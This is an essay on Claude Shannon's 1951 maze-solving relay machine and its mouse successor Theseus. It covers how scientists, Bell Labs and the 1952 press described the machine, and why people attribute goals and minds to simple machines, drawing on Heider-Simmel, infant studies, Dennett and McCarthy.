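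On the second run, the finger made two attempts, both in the best direction. *A* is now 1/3 and *D* is 1/16, so the probability of an agent rises to 84%. Two moves are little evidence, but for a learned route of 12 moves, through a corridor along three sides of Shannon's board, the probability is above 99.9%.

By this test, the machine looked like a device while it was searching and like an agent after it had learned. The low figure for the first run is partly unfair, because this version of the test assumes an agent that knows the maze and so counts every exploratory move as a mistake. A person feeling their way through a dark maze would score badly too. Orseau and colleagues' general framework also allows for agents that are uncertain about their surroundings, which would be a fairer comparison.

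The high figure for the second run depends on leaving Shannon's rules out of the list of possible devices, which in this version have no memory attached to squares. An observer who knew the rules and the relay settings could predict every movement on both runs and would have little need for a goal to explain either. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's prior knowledge.

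In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses as the basis for its own definition. They defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. The definition concerns how the system functions and doesn't require it to have experiences.

If the finger machine's policy is its table of stored directions, the test's result depends on how the maze changes. The machine stores a new exit if someone blocks a learned route, but under the goal strategy it stores nothing new if someone removes a partition and opens a shorter one. Lack of exposure to the shortcut does not fully explain this result, because the machine could not detect that the new route was shorter even if exploration led the finger through it.

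If the policy is the set of rules that controls the finger, the machine fails, because no experience could change those rules. Shannon changed them when he added the skip rule, so at this level the system that adapted was the machine together with its designer.

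## How the machine was described in the room, at Bell Labs and in the press

In 1951, people could describe Shannon's machine without a definition of purpose. The scientists who watched it joked about its mental health. Bell Labs told the public that it was telephone research, and the magazines that wrote about the mouse in 1952 called it clever. The relays did much the same thing throughout, so we can learn more from these descriptions about the speakers and the machine's appearance than about its circuit.

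### Jokes during the demonstration

The most openly psychological remarks in the printed session each followed something the finger did or something Shannon explained.

| Speaker | Remark | Occasion | What the circuit did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerard | "neurosis" | The finger was circling after Shannon moved the partitions | Followed stored directions that formed a ring |
| Shannon | "antineurotic" | He explained how the circling would end | Counted moves, and restored exploration after 24 |
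| Savage | "psycho" | He asked what the counter could recognise | Registered the number of moves and nothing about the path |
| Frank | "all too human" | Shannon had said what happens on a board with no goal | Kept exploring, because nothing closed the goal circuit |
| Brosin | George Orwell "should have seen this" | The same answer | The same |

Shannon also used the word "think" about his machine. In the circuit, the word could refer only to the stored directions, a few relays for the current run, and the relay that changed the strategy.

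Savage's correction is the most exact of these remarks. He observed that the machine had no way to recognise that it was "psycho" and detected only that it had gone on too long. The counter could not distinguish a loop from slow progress. If the finger had worked its way round a new barrier and was one move from the contact after 24 moves, the counter would still have sent it back to exploring.

Shannon used two names for the counter, though its function was the same. He called it the "discouragement circuit" in his typescript, which suggests that the machine lost heart and gave up a plan, and "antineurotic" in the session, which suggests that it recovered its health.

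Frank's joke was at least partly about people, who also keep looking for things that aren't there. Brosin's is harder to interpret. Orwell, who had died the year before, was famous for a novel about a state that watches and controls everyone. Brosin may have been thinking of the way the machine endlessly inspected every square, or the way the finger followed its rules, but he didn't explain.

Some later retellings attach these remarks to the wrong events. Lemov, in Limn, attaches "all too human" to the finger solving the maze and the Orwell remark to the loop. *The Man-Machines* correctly describes Frank as responding to the search for a missing goal. The counter freed the finger after six circuits, although Lemov writes that the machine could never leave its loop without outside help. The printed remarks also read more like banter than alarm, whereas Lemov says the machine unnerved the audience.

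### The editors' defence of analogies

Von Foerster, Mead and Teuber defended comparisons between machines and organisms in their introduction to the conference volume. Hayles quotes them as agreeing that anyone who wants to understand organisms ought to study organisms, not computers. They also allowed that differences between levels of organisation "may be more than quantitative". But they held that machine analogues are "no less helpful whenever they break down", because finding out how a nervous system or a social group differs from a machine takes experiments that, in their view, nobody would have considered without the analogue.

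Shannon's loop could have been the basis for an experiment with rats. A psychologist could train a rat on the same route, move the partitions as Shannon did, and count how many times the rat went round. If it always left after about the same number of moves, it might have something like a counter. If it left sooner each time the psychologist repeated the trick, the analogy would fail, because Shannon's counter always allowed 24 moves. That result would show that the rat carried something over from one loop to the next.

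This defence is too broad because it would justify any analogy, whether the analogy holds or fails. An analogy deserves credit only if it is specific enough to test. Gerard's "neurosis" was not, because he didn't say which neurosis he meant or which of its features the loop shared.

### Hayles on people as machines

Hayles objects that these comparisons shape how people understand humans and machines before anyone runs an experiment. Someone who says that a chicken is not like a tractor, she points out, has still described the chicken in terms of the tractor, and so has rejected the likeness but kept the assumptions that made the comparison possible. Likewise, when people compare human intelligence with an intelligent machine, the human becomes a special kind of information machine and the machine a special kind of human.

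She finds several such assumptions in Shannon's machine: that people and machines both seek goals, process information, and learn through corrective feedback until they reach a stable state, and that both tend towards homeostasis (keeping themselves steady) when they work properly.

The joke about neurosis is important to her case. She describes the Macy meetings as a contest between homeostasis and reflexivity, which she defines as turning a system's rules back on itself so that it behaves in more complex ways. She regards the finger's ring as a reflexive loop. If the ring is a neurosis, then machines can have neuroses as people do, and human neuroses can be modeled mechanically. The joke makes reflexivity look like an illness in a system that ought to be in equilibrium.

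The machine fits this reading badly. Its rules did not turn back on themselves. The goal strategy read four stored directions in turn, as it would on a good route, and the finger's behaviour became simpler, not more complex. The ring was also very stable. Without the counter, the finger would have gone round it until somebody moved a partition or cut the power. Shannon used the counter to break up a stable pattern, which is nearly the reverse of what the scheme requires. The assumption about corrective feedback fails too, because the circuit never measured how far the finger was from the goal.

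The general claim could still be true, since an audience can take a lasting idea from a machine it has misunderstood. But Shannon, at least, was wary of extending engineering terms to people. At the same conference, Alex Bavelas gave a talk on communication in groups. Hayles reports that Shannon told Bavelas he did not see "too close a connection" between information in the engineer's sense and what Bavelas was doing.

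### How serious was "neurosis"?

The talk of "neurosis" may have been joking shorthand. Shannon had just explained why the finger was circling, and the word is quicker to say than "a ring of stored directions". Savage then restated the joke in mechanical terms. Bigelow attacked Birch's account of animal communication as mentalist at the same meeting but did not object to "neurosis", which also suggests that nobody took the word as a claim.

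Several members of the group, however, did take breakdowns in machines seriously as models of illness. Bates (2014) points out in *Unity, Plasticity, Catastrophe* that many of the first cyberneticists had medical training. McCulloch had worked in psychiatric clinics, and Ashby practised as a psychiatrist while he developed his theory of stability. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that processes somewhat like certain mental disorders occur in computing machines.

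When the field was beginning, Wiener and Bigelow found that a steering mechanism that corrects too strongly can swing more and more widely. They asked Rosenblueth whether he knew of anything similar in medicine. He answered at once that people with certain injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, lose control of voluntary movements in the same way.

The parallel between a reaching hand and a badly adjusted rudder rests on shared mathematics. In both, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, so the error grows, as it did in an unstable homeostat. Nobody offered any shared mathematics for the finger's circular path and a neurosis, which may have shared only repetition.

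Shannon called the ring "a vicious circle, or a singing condition". Hayles notes that McCulloch and Pitts had earlier used "singing condition" for neuroses in their models of nerve networks, which makes Gerard's word look less like a random joke. But telephone engineers also used "singing" for the howl of positive feedback, and Shannon, who worked for a telephone company, could have meant that. Gerard, who studied nerves, could have heard the other meaning. Even the telephone sense fits only loosely, because a howl grows on each trip round the circuit and the finger's ring stayed the same.

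The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued in a 1947 lecture, which Bates describes, that a machine can't be ill because it can't create new norms for itself. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein had watched people with brain injuries recover by finding new ways of doing things or by moving to less demanding surroundings. Shannon's counter was more like a reset than a recovery, because it only returned the machine to a strategy he had already built into it.

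So most of the remarks were probably jokes, though they came easily to a group with a half-developed theory of mechanical illness. Hayles could reply that jokes carry assumptions, just as theories do. But to show that this session changed anyone's view of people, she would need evidence that someone described people differently afterwards because of it, and the printed remarks can't provide that.

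Lemov writes in Limn that in the early 1950s, American researchers studying what they called coercive persuasion began to treat a prisoner and his surroundings as one system. She thinks Shannon's audience treated the machine's finger and the maze the same way. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the name "milieu control" to the management of every message that reached a prisoner. Lemov argues that this research and Shannon's machine both grew out of theories of systems, but she doesn't show that the machine influenced the research.

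### Where the rat and the mouse came from

Hayles writes that Shannon called his device a maze-solving machine but that the Macy group "quickly dubbed it a rat". She cites the pages of the printed session, but neither "rat" nor "mouse" appears there. The volume's three editors, all members of the group, did use the word in their introduction, which refers to Shannon's "innocent rat" and was printed within a year or so of the session. Others may have used it in conversation, but the record doesn't show that the group adopted it.

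The editors had a good reason to choose the word "rat", since they were comparing the machine with psychologists' theories about rats. They were also writing about the finger, which had never been a mouse. That counts against the suggestion in *The Man-Machines* that they demoted Theseus from mouse to rat, perhaps without noticing. In Lemov's account in Limn, the editors' passing phrase becomes a proper name, "Rat", which she says people gave the machine fondly.

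The name "mouse" came from Shannon. Sugimoto found the idea of a magnetically driven mouse in Shannon's typescript on the finger machine. By March 1952 the mouse had appeared in a magazine, and McCulloch was speaking of "Shannon's mouse" at the next Macy meeting.

Minsky used the name "rat" for something that had no body. MIT Technology Review describes how, when starting up SNARC, he picked one point in its network and called it a "rat", then picked another to be the "cheese". Psychologists associated rats with mazes so closely that anything looking for a way through a maze could be called a rat.

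### A new body for the same circuit

The mouse gave Shannon's circuit a recognisable body. According to cyberneticzoo's *1952*, it had button eyes and a pipe-cleaner tail, neither of which had a function.

The new body required some changes. The finger was always attached to its carriage, but a person could pick the mouse up and put it down anywhere, so the machine now had to locate it. Sugimoto explains that reed switches, small contacts that close near a magnet, registered the mouse's position from below. The published counts of control relays rose from about 25 in the finger machine to 40 in the mouse, and locating the mouse may account for some of the increase. She thinks the main circuits stayed the same, but this is an inference, because neither Shannon's papers at the Library of Congress nor MIT has a circuit diagram of the mouse.

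The machine's mouse-shaped body influenced how people described it. A July 1952 *Electrical Engineering* article, reprinted in cyberneticzoo's *1952*, says the mouse set off after "a brief pause to get its bearings". A few paragraphs later, the article explains that when someone set the mouse down, a switch signalled its position, and the electromagnet that moved it took a moment to travel under the floor to the spot directly below.

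Scientists were describing the machine in mental terms before it had a mouse's shape. They had already used "neurosis" and "all too human" for the finger, which had no face. The mouse version looked like an animal and had a piece of cheese as its goal, and magazines called it "he". The two audiences were also too different for a fair comparison, since one was made up of researchers at a live demonstration and the other of people reading magazines.

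### The press and the film in 1952

*Popular Science* ran its article in March 1952 under the headline "This mouse is smarter than you are". According to MIT Technology Review, the magazine gave it more prominence than its advice on home repairs or its article about a new hot rod. The headline was wrong, because anyone looking down at the board could see a route that the mouse had to find by bumping into walls.

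Time followed on 19 May with "Mouse with a Memory". Its writer called Theseus cleverer than his Greek namesake, who could not trust his memory and had to unwind a ball of string to get out of the labyrinth. The writer said that the mouse showed "his talent" on the second trip, and that from a familiar part of the maze he dashed for the cheese "with confident precision".

The comparison with the string was better than the writer seems to have realised. The string stored the hero's route outside his head, along the passages, and Shannon's relays likewise stored a direction for each square of the maze outside the mouse. The machine was therefore more like the string than like the kind of memory the hero couldn't trust.

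The same article then gave Theseus less credit. "His brains are outside him, under the floor of the labyrinth," the writer explained, and inside him there was only a bar magnet. The writer concluded that he wasn't "much of a mouse", because the relays accounted for his smart behaviour. Time was wrong, however, to say that the relays remembered "all his successful moves", since they stored only the last exit from each square.

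*Life* published its pictures on 28 July, under a title Sugimoto gives as "A Better Mouse: A robot rodent masters mazes". Long exposures traced the mouse's path as a tangle of light on the first run and a clean line on the second, so readers could see the improvement at a glance. The pictures couldn't show the relays switching, so the mouse appeared to have done everything itself.

The *Electrical Engineering* article also distinguished the mouse from its mechanism. It opened with an electric mouse that had "a man-made super-memory", but it put "brain" in quotation marks and located the brain in the relays. "Super-memory" overstated a capacity of 50 binary digits. The article described the machine's significance more soberly, saying that the mouse could solve a problem by trial and error, remember the solution, add to it, and replace it when the problem changed.

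In the Bell Labs film, Shannon chose his words carefully. *The Man-Machines* quotes him as saying that solving a problem and remembering the solution involves some mental activity, "something akin, perhaps, to a brain". He then said that a small computing machine served as Theseus's brain, and that the "brain cells", "if you like", were behind a mirror. At the end he shut the mouse in a square with no exit and remarked that, like the rest of us, Theseus occasionally found himself in that situation.

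Reports that called the mouse clever often also said where the mechanism was. According to *The Man-Machines*, Shannon would point out that the maze was solving the mouse. This moved the "brain" from the mouse's head to the floor, but the relays were still called a brain, and readers still had to work out how much that word meant.

### Telephone research or a thinking machine?

Sugimoto shows that Bell Labs' official purpose for the machine in the 1950s was to improve telephone switching. A one-page article in an AT&T staff magazine, "Mighty (Memory) Mouse", focused on the machine's memory. It explained that the mouse's brain used the same relays as dial telephones and existed to provide basic knowledge for better service.

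In 1953 the journalist George Boehm took the same view, though he was writing in *Computers and Automation*, one of the first computer magazines. He described a telephone office as, in a sense, an elaborate game-playing machine, and wrote that Shannon's gadgets were a testing ground for new telephone ideas.

There was some substance to this. By 1955 the Bell System had more than 45 million telephones, over five times as many as in 1920, and faster switching was worth a lot of money. Shannon's typescript also listed the structure of the memory circuit as a possible patent.

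The public account overstated what the machine did. Time wrote that each telephone call is a mouse that must reach its cheese in the shortest possible time. Shannon's mouse found the cheese by trial and error and then kept whatever route it had found, short or long, which would have been too inefficient for a telephone exchange.

In a letter to a former teacher, quoted in *The Man-Machines*, Shannon gave a different purpose for Theseus, calling it "a demonstration device to make vivid the ability of a machine" to solve a problem by trial and error and remember the solution. The same chapter treats his line about telephones in the film as public relations. Managers worried that regulators would see a robot mouse as a frivolous use of the profits the government allowed the company.

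AT&T had reason to worry about regulators, because the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit against it and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, in 1949. The settlement of 1956 kept the group, including Bell Labs, out of business unrelated to communications, so it could not sell computers to outsiders. Sugimoto argues that this helps to explain why the company publicly tied the maze solver to telephones and not to computers. The settlement came too late to influence the articles of 1952, but the suit was already pending. Bell Labs had also always expected research to contribute to communications, so the link to telephones would have been useful even without the suit.

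Inside the company, people could speak more freely. In the memorandum of 4 March 1951 that chartered a new committee on digital computers, Hendrik Bode wrote that most people think of computers as devices for arithmetic, but that experience had shown this view to be inadequate. One also had to consider their logical side and see them as, in some sense, the beginnings of "thinking machines". He argued that logical rules seem to govern switching circuits, which only happen to have useful arithmetical properties. His example was Shannon's maze solver, with its few rules.

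For Bode, complete determination by rules connected relays with logic, and logic with thinking machines, though many people would take it as a reason to deny that a machine thinks. At the Macy meeting eleven days later, the psychological jokes were based instead on what the machine's finger appeared to be experiencing.

J. Meszar, who directed the switching department, made a similar case for telephone equipment in general. In a memorandum circulated on 9 March 1951, he described the rise of switching "from Practical Utility to Philosophical Heights" and called it a Cinderella that had suddenly gained social standing thanks to automatic computers. Switching systems, he wrote, receive information, analyse it, remember it, make logical decisions and act. By that standard, every telephone exchange in the country did what people found remarkable in the maze solver.

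In 1975 Bell Labs' official history made the computer interpretation public. As Sugimoto quotes it, Shannon had built an experimental device to demonstrate what telephone relays could do, and the mouse had prompted researchers to use the logical power of computers for more than numerical calculation. By then the company had developed electronic exchanges that were much like computers and had helped to create Multics, an early operating system that many people could use at once, so the old relay machine looked like a step towards both.

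Bode used the maze solver to illustrate the logical side of computing, and Shannon told the film's audience in 1952 that "a small computing machine" was the mouse's brain. Sugimoto's conclusion that nobody in the 1950s connected the maze solver with computers, and that Shannon never called it one, is therefore too strong. By 1975 Bell put more emphasis on the connection and was willing to include it in its own history, though that account still begins with telephone relays. According to cyberneticzoo's *1952*, Bell built several versions of the machine for demonstrations and was still showing them in November 1976.

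### The label of early machine learning

In 1956 Shannon helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, which MIT Technology Review describes as the founding event of artificial intelligence. Sugimoto observes that his part in the workshop and his papers on game-playing machines made the mouse a symbol of the field's early years. People also came to regard the mouse as the ancestor of the micromouse contests, in which small robots race through mazes, and a 1979 contest included a commemorative demonstration.

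*The Man-Machines* calls Theseus "artificially intelligent" and describes it as a working example of something the 1951 audience had pondered for years. The term "artificial intelligence" was not yet in use, so nobody in the room could have chosen that label, though this doesn't make it wrong.

MIT Technology Review instead calls the mouse a proof of concept for the idea that designers could reduce circuits to yes-or-no questions. Shannon had set out that idea in the late 1930s in his analysis of relay circuits, and telephone exchanges full of relays were already running. The mouse made the idea easy to see more than a decade later.

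People today most often describe the machine as an early learning machine. Kalat, in *Nervous System*, calls it "capable of learning from its mistakes and teaching itself how to improve". The machine did improve between its first run and its second, but its memory kept no record of its mistakes. In an unchanged maze, a third run under the goal strategy was no better than the second.

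## Why people see goals and minds in simple machines

Someone who says that Shannon's machine "knows the way" may mean only that its relays hold a direction for every square the finger has left, and that these directions lead to the contact. The speaker may be predicting where the finger will go when the operator puts it down in a familiar square. Or the speaker may believe that the machine has knowledge as a person does.

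Follow-up questions can distinguish these uses. Someone who is abbreviating can give the longer statement instead without losing any meaning, while someone who is predicting has to admit a mistake if the finger goes somewhere else. A speaker who believes the statement literally is committed to more than a description or prediction, and might hesitate to cut the power. Psychologists know much more about how readily people use mental words for moving objects than about whether those people are abbreviating, predicting or expressing a belief.

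### Triangles in a film

The best-known experiment came seven years before Shannon's demonstration. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The experimenters made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

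They asked a first group of 34 women simply to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living things, nearly always people, though two women saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. The one woman who used geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

The experimenters told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people, so their use of mental words means little, but their agreement is more informative. Thirty-five of them called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. The shapes had no faces, so the women must have got nearly all of this from how the shapes moved.

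In Heider and Simmel's film, the door moved only when a shape was touching it, whereas the shapes also moved when nothing was touching them. Heider and Simmel argue that this is why viewers saw the shapes moving the door and never the door pushing the shapes. If the door had moved about alone and the large triangle had not, they say, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle.

Two shapes that move one behind the other are more ambiguous. A viewer sees the rear shape chasing the other if she takes it as the source of the movement, and the front shape leading if she takes that as the source. Nearly everyone who saw the film forwards said the large triangle chased the other two shapes around the house. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, with the pair now behind the large triangle. Four of them said the pair chased the triangle and five said the triangle led the pair, depending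 on the characters they had already given the shapes.

The women's descriptions don't show whether they were using shorthand, predicting what the shapes would do, or expressing a belief that the shapes had minds. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. One student, clearly enjoying herself, wrote a mock melodrama with a villain and a "sweet circle". Nobody asked the women what they expected to happen next, or whether they thought a triangle could be angry.

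### What infants expect

Infants can't talk, so they can't abbreviate, and experiments with them come closer to isolating prediction. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small ball that reached a larger ball by jumping over a block. They then removed the block and showed the small ball either going straight to the large one or making the same jump as before, even though nothing was in its way.

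The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. The experimenters interpreted the longer looking as surprise, and inferred that the infants had expected the ball to take the shortest available path. Other infants had first seen the ball jump with the block behind it, where it obstructed nothing. They looked about equally at both endings, perhaps because the unnecessary jump gave them no basis for expecting either path.

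In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) then removed the signs that the ball was moving by itself, so that someone could equally have thrown it. Nine- and 12-month-old infants still looked longer at the needless jump. The paper concludes that infants start from the principle that actions are efficient ways of reaching an end, not from a list of features that mark out living things. Although infants can see a goal without self-started motion, later work reviewed in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) found that they did so more readily when an object moved by itself than when another object had launched it.

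Infants also seem to fill in what they can't see. When a screen hid the place the ball jumped over, 12-month-olds looked longer if the experimenters lifted the screen and there was no obstacle behind it. The jump is physically possible without an obstacle, but it makes sense only if there is one.

The effect is real but modest. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) pooled 15 papers with 1,020 infants and found that they looked longer at inefficient movements by 0.43 standard deviations. Infants showed no reliable difference in control conditions, where the earlier movement had also been inefficient. The paper also found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily, which would make 0.43 too high. However, *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) found a clear difference in a recent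 control experiment, where 24 one-year-olds looked for an average of 17.3 seconds at a needless detour and 10.0 seconds at a direct approach. In two companion experiments, infants of the same age did not expect one character to clear the obstacle that would most help another.

Looking time is hard to interpret because infants may look longer at something merely because it looks new. Because of such doubts, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) examined 76 studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* and found that both kinds of novelty matter. In the jumping-ball experiment, the surprising ending used the familiar movement, so a preference for what merely looks new would have hidden the effect.

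Shannon's machine would have surprised these infants. If the finger has learned a roundabout route because of a partition, it still takes that route after the operator removes the partition, which is equivalent to the jump over nothing. But when the operator blocks a learned route, the finger finds another way out of the square. Csibra suggests that this kind of adjustment prompts infants to look for a goal.

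### Goals without minds

An infant can expect a ball to take an efficient path without supposing that the ball wants anything. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the distinction with two answers to the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" justifies the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's desire for that result.

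Csibra and Gergely think that children first explain actions by goals alone and add minds later, so an explanation by goals is not just a shortened version of one that includes minds. They predicted that people with autism, who often find it hard to judge what others believe, would have no trouble with goals. By 2003 Csibra could cite two studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as others did.

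Describing the ball in terms of beliefs and desires usually adds nothing to the prediction. If the ball's beliefs match its surroundings, "it wants to reach the other ball and believes the block is solid" predicts the same path as the goal and the block alone. Beliefs improve the prediction when someone acts on a false one. For example, walking to a shop that closed yesterday is sensible only if the man thinks it is still open.

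When people talked about the "goal" of Shannon's machine in 1951, they mostly meant the place where its run would end. This use of the word does not require the machine to want anything.

### The finger, the mouse and the tortoise

In the same years, W. Grey Walter, a neurologist in Bristol, built machines that gave observers even more reason to talk about goals. *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland's history of a British cybernetics club to which Walter belonged, calls his "tortoises" the first autonomous mobile robots and the first explicitly used to study ideas about the brain. McCulloch, Pitts and Shannon all attended the club's meetings.

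A tortoise was a three-wheeled cart under a shell, with a light sensor that turned with the steering. It wandered in the dark. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped turning and the tortoise moved towards the light. It veered away from very bright light. If the shell touched something, the tortoise stopped responding to light for a while, and pushed and turned until it was clear. As the battery ran down, bright light stopped repelling the tortoise, so it could follow a lamp into a hutch and recharge.

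| Cue | Finger machine | Mouse | Tortoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-started motion | Partly: the carriage that moved the finger was in view | Yes, to the eye: the magnet was under the floor | Yes: it carried its motors and battery |
| Detours round obstacles | Yes, after striking them | Yes, after striking them | Yes, after touching them |
| Persistence | Searched until it touched the contact | Searched until it touched the cheese | Wandered until it sensed a light |
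| Arrival | Stopped, with a lamp and a bell | Stopped at the cheese | Hovered near a lamp, or stopped in its hutch |
| Straighter path when an obstacle goes | Not on a learned route | Not on a learned route | Yes, if the light is in view |

The mouse seemed to move by itself more than the finger did only because Shannon hid the mechanism that drove it. According to Heider and Simmel, when two things move together, people credit the movement to whichever one also moves alone. The finger never moved without its carriage, which viewers could see. They saw nothing else moving with the mouse, so it looked like the source of its own movement.

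The tortoise and the finger differ most in when they look purposeful. A tortoise headed for a visible lamp on its first trial and did no better on its hundredth, while the finger took wrong turns on its first run and went directly to the contact on its second. Someone who judged by efficient movement would see a goal in the tortoise at once, but in the finger only after it had learned.

Walter knew every component of his tortoise but still described it in language that suggested a mind. He put a small lamp on its nose that went out whenever the light sensor found a light. In front of a mirror, the tortoise approached the reflection of its own lamp, which made the lamp go out. With no reflection to attract the tortoise, the lamp came on again, and the cycle repeated, so the machine flickered and jigged. Walter wrote that anyone who saw this in an animal might take it as evidence of some self-awareness.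 He didn't quite claim that the tortoise was self-aware, and his remark is also a good warning about the evidence people accept in animals, since a lamp and a sensor were enough to produce this behavior.

### Robots and chatbots

Experiments with current machines come closer to measuring what people believe about them, though many still measure something else. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. The researchers varied a chatbot's design features and how sociably it talked. People who used the most humanlike version rated it 0.39 higher on a scale of how "humanlike" it was than people who used the plainest one (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Changing both the design and the conversation had a positive effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but changing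 only one had mixed results.

The rise in ratings is convincing, but its meaning is less clear. A chatbot designed to talk like a person really is more humanlike, and a user can accurately say so without believing it has a mind.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 directly whether they believed any AI system could feel or perceive from its own point of view. The median researcher put the probability that such a system already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The averages were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority gave much larger figures. These numbers may be out of date, because AI systems have changed a lot since then. Still, people were already talking about chatbots in mental terms every day, so the low medians make it risky to infer what people believe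 from the words they use.

People may also respond to a robot as if it had a mind, yet call it a programmed machine when asked. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* describes these as two conflicting intuitions. This description would also fit a scientist who laughs at a "neurotic" relay circuit.

People can see a mind in a machine that has no face or friendly voice. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* separates "aligned" anthropomorphism, which a designer invites with humanlike features, from "emergent" anthropomorphism, in which people see human traits in a machine that wasn't designed to look human. The finger belongs in the emergent class. The mouse is closer to the aligned class, though it resembled an animal rather than a person.

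### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account on three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the currents and forces. From the design stance, one relies on what the parts are for, as when Shannon's audience expected the move counter to restore exploration after 24 moves. From the intentional stance, one asks what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. *Rethinking personhood and agency* quotes Dennett calling the intentional stance an "extraordinarily powerful tool".

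Explaining a machine by its intentions is most useful to someone who can't explain it in other ways. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* gives the example of a person who thinks of a virtual assistant as "intending" to improve a schedule because the software is too complicated to follow.

The main objection is that the stance is too easy to apply. One can say that a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett raised this example himself in "True Believers" (1981), and replied that applying the stance to a lectern predicts nothing we couldn't already predict without it. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he added that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description contains some mistakes.

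By that standard, the finger's second run has a pattern, but a coarse one. Predicting each move requires the rules and the contents of up to 50 relays. The description "It wants to reach the contact and knows the way" is far shorter and correctly predicts where the finger will end up from any square it has visited, but it gets the route wrong whenever a shorter one is open. The stance is therefore useful to a spectator who cares about the destination. Dennett's reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that belief requires experience, because they will answer that a useful summary of a machine's movements isn't a belief.

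### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended using mental words for much simpler machines. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) calls such a description legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. A description can be legitimate without being useful. McCarthy, partly as a provocation, ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too hot, too cold or all right. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat.

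He found a more practical case in his own heating system. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered which thermostat had a false belief. Neither did; the downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Each of these words was shorthand for a statement about signals and valves, and together they helped him narrow down where to look for the fault.

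*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives six reasons for describing a program in mental terms even when we have its complete listing. Among them, we may be unable to observe the program's current state, a simulation may take too long, and the mental description may yield general statements that no number of simulations would. The first reason applies to the Macy audience, who knew only the machine's rules, though people say they knew the mechanism. Nobody watching the finger could read 50 relays or work through the rules as fast as the motors ran, so "it remembers the way" expressed about as much as a spectator could know.

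McCarthy also held that the beliefs ascribed to a machine should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with new information, and explain what the machine does as a way to reach its goals. A description with fewer beliefs is better if it explains as much. One could ascribe to Shannon's machine a belief for each visited square, such as "from here, the way to the goal is east". After a successful search these beliefs are consistent, since they all lead to the contact. When the finger is going round a ring of four squares, they contradict one another, because following all four never leads to the goal. McCarthy allowed for inconsistent beliefs in machines and people, but the ascription fits worst when the finger is circling, which is also when the audience used psychological words.

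John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program could by itself produce a mind, often joked about the thermostat. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and being told the three beliefs. The serious objection is that a theory of belief should explain what people have and thermostats lack, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both fails to explain belief. McCarthy replied that leaving out the simplest cases is like starting the numbers at two because nobody needs to count nothing or one thing, even though a number system works better with zero and one.

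The reply is a good defence of the thermostat as a limiting case, but McCarthy's test of legitimacy is still a problem for it. If a person believes that a room is too cold, we can expect her to say so when asked, put on a jumper or complain about the landlord. The thermostat's "belief" has at most one such consequence, a signal to the furnace, so the word doesn't express the same information about the thermostat as it does about the person, as the test requires. McCarthy's claim that such descriptions are useful is stronger, especially for comparing machines. "It has a way to the goal from every square it has visited" is true of both the finger machine and the mouse, despite their different bodies and relay counts.

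### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the brain anatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined building a series of small carts with sensors wired to their motors. In one, each of two light sensors drives the motor on its own side. A light on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart turns right, away from the light, and slows down once it is in the dark, which makes it look afraid. If the wires are crossed, the cart looks aggressive, because it turns towards the light and speeds up until it hits the light.

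Braitenberg drew from this his law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". It is fairly easy to invent a mechanism that behaves in an interesting way, and much harder to work out the mechanism by watching it. Many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and observers tend to guess one more complicated than the real one. Someone who saw only the finger's second run through Shannon's maze couldn't tell whether the machine had stored a direction for each square, a recording of motor commands, or a complete plan of the maze.

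One objection is that scientists can experiment as well as watch. An experimenter can start the finger from a different square to rule out the recording, and change the size of the ring to find out what ends the circling. In a ring of four squares, the finger leaves after six laps, which might suggest that the machine counts laps. But if the finger shuttles between two squares, it leaves after about 12 trips there and back. Both cases take about 24 moves, so the machine isn't counting laps. Slowing the motors would then show whether it counts moves or measures time.

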